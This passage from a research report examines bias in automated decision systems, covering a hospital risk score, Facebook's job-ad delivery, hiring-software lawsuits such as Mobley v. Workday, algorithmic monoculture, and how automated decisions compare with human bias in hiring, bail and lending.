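The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed the tool to predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, without adding race or a new statistical method.

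Statisticians call this fault label bias. The label is the outcome that software learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examined the hospital case to test whether the choice of inputs matters too. When the label is faulty, giving the software more information can do harm. For example, living near a specialist clinic may raise a patient's bills but have little to do with how ill the patient is. A tool that uses this distance will then predict bills more accurately but be less accurate about who needs care.

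Obermeyer and colleagues measured who would be offered extra help, but did not follow the patients the tool passed over to see how many became sicker. The harm to those patients' health is therefore inferred, though the inference is reasonable if the programmes work as well as hospitals believe.

### Who sees a job advert

An employer buying a job advert on Facebook can choose a broad audience, such as all the adults in a city. Facebook's software then selects which of those people see the advert, favouring those it predicts will respond. As a result, the advert can reach mostly men or mostly women even when the employer chose to include both.

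A lopsided audience does not by itself prove bias. More women than men may be online that day, rival advertisers may be paying more to reach women, or fewer women may have the right qualifications. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controlled for these explanations by running adverts in pairs. Both jobs in a pair required the same qualifications, but one had more male workers and the other had more female workers. One pair sought delivery drivers for Domino's, the pizza chain, and for Instacart, a grocery service. The researchers ran both adverts at the same time for the same target audience, so whatever affected who saw one should have affected who saw the other. Facebook still showed the Domino's advert to a larger share of men and the Instacart advert to a larger share of women.

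The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so online job advertising can avoid it. They needed no special access, since any advertiser can buy two adverts and read the audience figures.

The campaign group Global Witness ran simpler tests in six countries, including the Netherlands, France and India. Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mainly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mainly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. The skew was milder for some other jobs. The audience was 75 percent male for pilot adverts and 77 percent female for psychologist adverts, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *International NGO alleges Facebook is using discriminatory algorithms to promote job adverts*. These tests are weaker evidence than the paired adverts because mechanics and preschool teachers need different qualifications, but they show the same pattern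 in very different countries.

Women's rights groups took the Global Witness results to equality bodies. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had engaged in indirect discrimination by sex (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Indirect discrimination is roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact. The institute decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

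The Dutch ruling against Meta depended partly on the burden of proof. The campaigners could show that the audience was skewed but could not inspect the software, and the institute ruled against Meta because the company failed to demonstrate that its algorithm did not discriminate. That is a fair way to treat a party that holds all the evidence, but the ruling did not establish how the algorithm works.

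France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to make its delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the ruling in November. Neither body can force a company to comply. No one knows how many women missed a job because they never saw the advert.

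### Claims that companies paid to settle

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them applied with her real date of birth and was rejected at once. The next day she sent the same application with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. She had in effect carried out a paired audit with a single pair. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, which is at most about $1,800 for each person rejected, and denied wrongdoing.

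The alleged fault in this case was a simple rule about age, although commentators often call the settlement the first in America over AI discrimination. The rule would be disparate treatment whether a computer or a clerk applied it. Such a rule produces the same result every time, so even one pair of applications was strong evidence.

SafeRent Solutions sells scores that landlords use to judge prospective tenants. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent a flat using a housing voucher, under which the government pays much of the rent. SafeRent gave her a score of 324, below the 443 that the building's managers required. She offered evidence that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the managers said they did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

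Louis and other renters sued SafeRent in 2022. They alleged that its score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored housing vouchers, and so underrated people whose rent the government largely guaranteed. Black and Hispanic renters in Massachusetts are more likely to use vouchers and tend to have lower credit scores, so a score that worked this way would have a disparate impact on them. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed, but no court tested the renters' statistics. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting fault. It also agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation had validated the score.

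The student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle claims by Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell, without admitting liability. Campbell alleged that the company's software for refinancing loans used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who fail to repay their student loans. Two nurses with the same salary and savings could get different offers because of where they had studied. Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, so the college acted as a proxy for race.

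Campbell also accused Earnest of automatically refusing some applicants because of their immigration status and of failing to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement required the company to start testing. A default rate helps somewhat in predicting whether borrowers will repay, and Earnest might have argued in court that this justified its use. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the extra accuracy justified the unequal effect.

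Amazon scrapped a hiring tool that was biased against women. In 2018 the news agency Reuters reported that the company had started building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The developers trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The developers corrected these faults but could not be sure that the software would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so the case shows how a hiring tool can pick up bias but not that anyone was denied a job because of it.

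### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. He alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

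A hundred rejections alone are weak evidence of bias, since popular jobs attract hundreds of applicants. Mobley would need to show that Workday's tools give older applicants worse results than younger ones. The court has not yet weighed evidence on that, and most of the argument so far has been about what the law allows.

In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software company can be liable for discrimination, even though employers do the hiring, if they have handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged. She dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but his disparate impact claim remained. The EEOC had supported Mobley on liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but it later deleted the guidance it had cited. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using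 disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion went further. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue under the statutes.

In May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), so that other people could join. The collective action covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools allegedly denied a recommendation at any time since 24 September 2020. Workday said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during that period.

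Certification required little proof and was not a finding against Workday, though headlines made it sound like one. At this stage a judge asks whether the plaintiffs have plausibly alleged that one policy affected them all, and the only consequence is a notice inviting people to join the case. Workday can ask the court to break up the group after both sides have gathered evidence.

Workday argued that the group had no members, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to a tool called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advert and tells the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She reasoned that a "low" result could count as a refusal to recommend, even if a person makes the final decision. Workday also said that employers can switch the tool off or ignore it. If many do, it will be harder to prove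 that the tool kept anyone from getting a job.

People had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (*Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, 2026). The day before that deadline, Lin rejected an argument that could have ended the age claim, according to HR Dive (2026). Workday had contended that the federal law on age discrimination lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts had held. Lin also dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs try again. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought that press coverage exaggerated the order's importance, and described its effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

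Lin ruled on the rewritten claims on 22 June 2026. She found that California's discrimination law could apply even to people outside the state who were seeking jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the new disability claim proceed. It alleges that the software marks people down for employment gaps, which can be a proxy for illness. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it. Workday called the claims false and said that its technology looks only at job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That response does not refute a claim about proxies, because an employment gap can look like a fact about qualifications.

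In a decision reported on 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against her ruling on age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The appeals court may therefore have to wait until the case ends to consider whether applicants can bring such claims. In January Lin said the evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and she questioned whether they could handle a class action. No court has yet found Workday's software biased.

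### Hidden reports on job applicants

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, in January 2026 under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They do not allege bias. Congress passed the act when companies were compiling reports on people's finances and character and selling them to lenders and employers. It requires an employer to tell applicants and get their permission before obtaining such a report, and it lets applicants dispute mistakes.

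Eightfold scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a law firm's note on the lawsuit against the company. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold gathers data from social media and other online sources, and that its customers include Microsoft and Chevron (*Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). They also allege that the software labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer has read their application (*AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, Akin Gump, 2026). They argue that the score and the profile behind it are a consumer report, so Eightfold should have followed the rules for one.

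In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the act does not cover programs that analyse information applicants supply, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The outcome may depend largely on where the data come from. A program that reads only the résumé an applicant submitted looks like an employer's own filing system, while a company that collects outside information about strangers and sells ratings of them looks more like a credit bureau.

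The plaintiffs do not need to compare groups, which is the hardest part of Mobley's case. If they win, applicants would learn that a score exists and have a chance to challenge the information used to produce it. The score could still be biased, because a report can be properly disclosed and free of factual errors but still underrate older people.

### Who could see the bias

Few of the people affected could have discovered the bias alone. A patient did not know that a score had kept her out of a care programme, and a woman who was never shown an advertisement for a mechanic's job did not know she had missed it. Lawsuits over hiring software are still rare, and experts have said this could be partly because many applicants do not know when an employer uses it, according to Claims Journal. The iTutorGroup applicant discovered the alleged rule because it was crude and the answer came quickly.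 If the software had only taken a few points off her score, she would probably have learned nothing from a second application.

The companies are better placed to test their systems for bias, but they can keep the results private. In June 2026 Workday said publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. That same month Law360 reported that Workday would not have to give Mobley's lawyers its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it. Workday also kept its customer list private. In a tentative ruling on how people could join the case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that disclosing the list might harm the company and proposed that applicants type in the names of employers themselves.

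Even the successful challenges took years. The hospital patients' scores dated from 2013 to 2015, and the study of them appeared in late 2019. iTutorGroup and SafeRent each settled more than three years after the rejection that prompted the case against it. The complaint behind the French ruling on Facebook relied on tests from 2023, two years after researchers published the stronger evidence from paired adverts. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, and in 2026 the two sides were still arguing over what evidence his lawyers could see.

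## Why does bias matter more as machines take over more decisions?

A recruiter who marks down older applicants harms only the people whose applications she reads. If a software company builds the same bias into its product, the product can repeat it at hundreds of employers. How much this matters depends partly on how many decisions software already makes or influences, and there seems to be no public count for most kinds of decision.

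### How many decisions are automated?

The best figures are for hiring. In December 2025 SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 62 percent worked for organisations that used AI somewhere, but only 27 percent for ones that used it in recruiting. The share whose organisations let AI judge applicants is probably lower still, because common uses in recruiting include scheduling interviews and placing job adverts. However, the share of applicants affected could be higher than the share of employers, because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use AI in HR. Among the largest organisations, 60 percent did so, compared with 33 percent of small ones.

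Other estimates are much higher. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90 percent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. For example, a filter that rejects every applicant without a driving licence is an algorithm, but few HR managers would call it AI.

Estimates of how often software rejects people on its own also vary. In a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a careers company, 19 percent of hiring managers said AI screened out some candidates using rules set by people, and 6 percent said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. According to a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, another careers company, 21 percent of companies reject applicants without human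 review.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers that automate recruitment probably make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and with fewer safeguards than the law requires for such decisions. The employers had volunteered to take part, so they may not be typical.

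The largest figure cited is the 1.1 billion applications that employers rejected through Workday's software from September 2020, which Law and the Workplace, a law firm's blog, took from the company's court filings. The figure doesn't measure how many applications AI rejected. Workday says that employers can leave the AI features off and that its AI cannot reject anyone without their participation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The figure also counts applications, not people, and most applications fail whether a person or software reads them. Still, so many decisions pass through this one company's products that a fault in them could affect many people.

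The data are poorer outside hiring. The estimate that hospital risk tools score 200 million people a year came from the industry, in 2019 or earlier. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes US federal agencies as increasingly using AI to detect fraud, but there is apparently no total for the people they score. Lenders have scored borrowers by computer for decades, so software may decide a large share of loans even if that share hasn't risen recently. None of the hiring surveys separates language models from older software, so nobody can say how many decisions about people now involve a language model.

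The claim that machines are taking over more decisions is therefore best supported in hiring, though much of the evidence is about what employers plan to do. In a survey by the Institute of Student Employers, 70 percent of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years, according to ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). SHRM found that 87 percent of the heads of HR it surveyed forecast greater use of AI in their field in 2026, up from 83 percent the year before.

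### A small gap over many people

Suppose that screening software selects 25 percent of men for interview and 23 percent of equally qualified women. For every million women who apply, 20,000 fewer get interviews than would at the men's rate. Yet the impact ratio, which is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

A recruiter with the same bias who read 500 women's applications a year would deny them about ten interviews, too few to distinguish from chance. Together, 2,000 such recruiters would do as much harm in a year as the software does to a million applicants. Replacing them with the software would not change the total if they all had exactly that bias, but people's biases vary. An experiment on large US employers by Patrick Kline and others found a gap of about two points between applicants with distinctively white and Black names,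 and the gap differed greatly from one employer to the next. Software can spread one employer's or developer's bias to everyone who buys it.

Bommasani and colleagues counted such losses in a real system, using records from pymetrics, a company whose software judges job applicants by how they play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications through it to 156 employers. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had also looked at the combined figures and found nothing that warranted scrutiny.

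The combined figures hid large differences between jobs. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions had an impact ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants, by a margin too large to be chance. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to those positions. If the software had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful group in the positions that failed the test, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

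These totals are probably too low, because about 60 percent of applicants did not state their race. They also rest on the assumption that the groups were equally suited to the jobs, which the study did not test. Recruiters could still interview people the software did not recommend, but they probably reconsidered few of them, because the average position received 2,404 applications, which would take a full working week to read at one minute each.

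### The same mistakes everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, showed that this can hurt employers as well as applicants. If two firms rank the same applicants with their own recruiters, they make different mistakes, and one may hire a good applicant whom the other overlooked. If both adopt an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, each makes fewer mistakes, but together they can end up with worse staff because they make the same ones.

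Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer interviews the top quarter. If the employers decide independently, an applicant's chance of being turned down by all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6 percent. If they share one model that gives each applicant the same score every time, the chance is 75 percent.

| | Ten independent screeners | Ten employers sharing one model |
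|---|---|---|
| Interviews offered | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Applicants with no interview | 56 | 750 |
| Applicants with ten interviews | 0 | 250 |

The number of interviews is the same, but with a shared model 250 people get all of them. Suppose one of the ten independent screeners rejects everyone who has taken time off to care for a child. A mother who has done so still has nine other chances, but she has none if all ten employers use that screener.

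Real screeners' decisions are always correlated to some degree, and they should be. For example, every bus company should reject an applicant who cannot drive. Software is a concern if it makes employers agree more than the applicants' qualifications warrant.

The pymetrics records suggest that hiring software can reject the same person repeatedly, more often than chance would. Of the people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10 percent for all four. Independent decisions at its average rejection rate of 41.8 percent would have rejected about 3 percent for all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected every time, which is also more than chance would produce. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so many positions shared one, although very few people applied to different employers with the same model. Different models could also reject the same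 person for the same poor performance, because pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for every new application, including those to other employers.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed Kline's experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Kline's team had made the applications about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Kline's team also seldom sent the same résumé twice, so Bommasani's team had to treat similar résumés as the same person.

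The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models to see what would have happened if each had applied everywhere. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models. When applicants instead applied to a selection of plausible jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

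The pymetrics models were not language models, and an employer that wants a language model can choose from many developers. But that choice offers less protection than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. Models from the same company agreed more than others. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

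Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each employer interviewed the top-rated quarter of its applicants. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had decided independently, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, since the simulation did not account for how well people fitted the jobs.

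Post-training also seems to make models more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten models from different developers a vacancy and two invented applicants, and asked which to invite for interview. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model's result were decided by a coin toss, about 1 percent of applicants would be shut out. The models shut out 5.6 percent before post-training and 17.3 percent after it. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualities such as skills and experience, which employers would welcome. But the share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent between demographic groups, mainly because most of the models shared a bias against older applicants.

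Some economists doubt that monoculture does much damage overall. When several employers want the same person, she can accept only one job, so the others must make offers to someone else. Kim and colleagues allowed for this in a second simulation. Applicants who found work got employers they liked better when all the employers used the same model, because those with several offers could choose. Monoculture also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Under monoculture, someone who made 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who made one, compared with seven times when employers ranked applicants at random. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concluded from a mathematical model of a hiring market that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

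These results weaken the claim that monoculture makes everyone worse off. They are less reassuring about bias, because a total can stay the same while one group bears the losses. In Kim's simulation, the average for satisfied applicants excluded everyone who got no job.

### People who follow biased advice

Employers and public agencies often answer concerns about bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Britain's welfare department relied on this argument when it kept using its model for benefit advances. The argument works only if the person would notice biased advice and overrule it.

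Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a description of one of 16 jobs, half well paid and half badly paid, and had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was a plainly unqualified man. Participants who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

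Participants first chose without any advice. They then did three more rounds with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. In one round the advice was neutral, in another it was moderately biased and in another it was severely biased. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, but took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models. The results for the well-paid jobs were:

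| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often people favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, people treated the groups about equally. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted a little only when the advice was completely one-sided. Participants who said afterwards that the advice was poor had often followed it anyway.

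Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates. The test, a timed sorting task common in workplace bias training, measured how readily they linked racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it first made choices that were about 13 percent less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is weak support for bias training as a remedy.

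The experiment probably overstates how easily biased software would sway a professional. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and their choices had no real consequences. More importantly, the four serious candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. A recruiter who saw the software reject an obviously better candidate might well object. The experiment did not test this, because the software never recommended the unqualified man.

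Still, near-ties are common in hiring, and a small bias changes the outcome mostly in those cases. A reviewer who sees one application at a time also has little chance of noticing a pattern. If the software picks Mr O'Brien over Mr Washington for a management job, either choice looks reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone counts several hundred such choices. Many reviewers never see the rejected applications at all. In practice, doctors who could have corrected the biased hospital score did little to change which patients got extra care. Ugale warns that fraud examiners can also rely too heavily on a risk score, and argues that agencies should test how their staff use a tool as well as whether its model is accurate.

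Human review is therefore a weak safeguard against the bias that is hardest to see, unless the reviewer forms a view before reading the advice or someone checks the combined decisions afterwards. Human review also affects what an audit should measure, because an audit of the software alone would miss whether a recruiter corrects its bias or adds to it.

### When decisions become data

A biased decision can also affect the next system. To build a model for a job, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job and trained the model to distinguish them from random players. Suppose a bank hired its present analysts through recruiters who preferred confident risk-takers, although cautious analysts would have served the bank just as well. The model learns that analysts take risks and recommends applicants who do. Five years later the bank trains a new model on its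 current analysts, and the data seem to support the preference more strongly than before. If women on average play the games more cautiously, the bank will keep rejecting women at a higher rate than men without ever recording anyone's sex.

The bank is unlikely to discover the mistake, because it sees how the people it hired perform but not how the cautious applicants it rejected would have performed. Recruiters face the same problem, but several recruiters with different tastes will hire some cautious people, and if those people do well, the bank has evidence that it was wrong. If a single strict model rejects them all, the bank never gets that evidence. The pymetrics records cover recommendations, not hires, so they cannot show how often this happens.

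When employers use language models to screen résumés, the models' preferences can change how applicants write. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models prefer résumés they have written themselves to those written by people or other models, even when the quality of the content is the same. They put the bias against human-written résumés at 67 to 82 percent across major models. Applicants who learn of this have a reason to use the same model as the employer, and the résumés employers receive will then look increasingly like that model's work. This puts people who write their own résumés at a disadvantage, and if they tend to be older or poorer, the model's preference for its own style becomes a bias against those groups.

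### One system is easier to inspect

Centralising decisions in software also makes bias easier to study and correct. Nobody could ask 495 recruiters to judge the same 939 people, but Bommasani and colleagues did the equivalent with software and obtained nearly 465,000 decisions. A recruiter may not remember a rejection from last spring or know the real reason for it, whereas an auditor can run a paired audit on a model. Changing a model is also much faster than changing the habits of thousands of doctors. When the makers of the hospital risk score changed what it predicted, they removed most of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score in their own national data.

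This is a good argument for auditing, but auditing helps only if someone with access looks for bias. Bommasani and colleagues needed an agreement that gave them the data and barred pymetrics from vetoing their findings, while Mobley's lawyers have failed to get Workday's bias tests. An audit can also miss bias if it is done the wrong way. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its models and, judging by the combined figures, seemed to have succeeded.

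Some harms are also invisible to any single employer. If ten companies each reject the same woman, each sees one unsuccessful applicant, and an audit of any one company would find nothing unusual. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to standardise bias audits so the regulators can measure how much different firms' biases overlap. Kim and colleagues note that much of the data needed to compare language models already exists, because developers routinely test them on the same questions.

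## Are automated decisions more biased than the human decisions they replace?

Biased software can still treat people more fairly than the staff it replaced. An employer that gives up a biased screening tool has to hand the applications to recruiters, who also discriminate. The strongest objection to the alarm about machine bias is that finding bias in software does not show that people would have done better. When researchers have compared the two, algorithms have often done better, though rarely on every measure.

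### How much human employers discriminate

The best evidence on human employers comes from paired audits. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, using 4,870 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience did.

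Better qualifications did not close the gap in callbacks. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names, and the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most employers gave no sign of a preference, because 83 percent of the adverts produced no calls. Of the 220 employers that did call someone, 111 favoured white names, 46 favoured Black names and 63 treated the two equally. Each advert received at most four résumés, so some of those differences must be luck, and the experiment is much better evidence about employers in general than about any one of them. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that they counted calls, not job offers or wages, and that some employers may not have noticed the race a name implied.

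Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed their experiment to measure discrimination at individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 very large employers, applying for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, with each job in a different county. Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.92. On average, these employers would pass the four-fifths rule, whereas the employers tested in 2001 would fail it. This difference does not prove that discrimination declined, because the largest companies may always have been less biased than the rest.

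Discrimination also varied widely between companies. The most biased fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated against Black applicants, using a method in which about one in twenty identifications should be wrong. Those 23 accounted for nearly 40 percent of the lost contacts. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants over 40 lost 0.6 points.

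Kline's team made its Black and white applicants equally qualified, but the pymetrics applicants may not have been. The gap between the team's ratio of 0.92 and the 0.90 for Black applicants in the pymetrics records therefore doesn't show that software is slightly more biased than people. A fair comparison would give the same applicants to software and to people. Researchers have begun to send language models the kind of paired applications that Kline's team sent to employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that none of the models it tested from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names.

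The human decisions used as the baseline may themselves have been partly automated. Kline's team applied through company websites, some of which may have screened applications automatically. The team found that the gaps varied little between the outside firms that run such websites, so screening software probably does not explain why some companies discriminated more than others, though it could still have contributed to the average gap.

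### Judges and a bail algorithm

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction, so it is a good case for comparing people with software. Under New York law at the time, judges had to consider whether the defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict this from several hundred thousand past New York City cases.

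Comparing the algorithm with the judges is hard because outcomes are known only for the defendants whom judges released. If the algorithm would release a man whom a judge jailed, nobody can know whether he would have returned to court. The judge may also have had a good reason for jailing him that is not in the file, such as his behaviour at the hearing.

The researchers got around this by using differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80 people free, as under the strict judge, and the researchers can check the records to see which of them missed court. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better.

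In a simulation of the whole city, the algorithm chose better than the judges. It could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed appearances. Judges were releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. Mullainathan, who co-wrote both the bail study and the résumé experiment, has written that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge's decisions vary from day to day.

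When the algorithm ranked defendants only by risk, Black and Hispanic people made up about the same share of those jailed as they did under the judges. The researchers could lower that share by adding a limit, with little loss of accuracy. But the limit worked by ranking each racial group separately, which is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment. The algorithm therefore made the disparity easier to reduce, but someone would still have had to decide to reduce it.

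Missed court dates are a better record than arrests because they depend less on where the police patrol. The simulation still leaves out other things judges care about, such as whether a defendant will lose a job or leave children without a parent. No judge used the algorithm, so the study also cannot show what would happen in a courtroom.

### Online and face-to-face lenders

Mortgages allow an unusually clean test of whether lenders overcharge some groups. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies sponsored by the US government, take over the risk of default on many home loans. In return they charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Once the lender has paid the fee, it has no reason to charge a riskier borrower more. If a Black borrower and a white borrower with the same fee pay different interest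 rates, the risk of default does not justify the difference.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) used this method in the working paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* to compare conventional lenders with online lenders that rely on algorithms. They estimated that discrimination caused lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million applications from minority borrowers from 2009 to 2015. They found no discrimination in the online lenders' approvals, and less in their prices than in those of conventional lenders. They suggested that removing face-to-face contact can reduce discrimination.

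The published version is less favourable to the algorithms, so citing the working paper as proof that algorithms charge minorities less overstates the case. Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly more than other equally risky borrowers, at a cost of over $450 million a year across all lenders. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was similar at online lenders and other lenders. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, the online lenders' gap was smaller for loans issued between 2009 and 2015 and for refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019.

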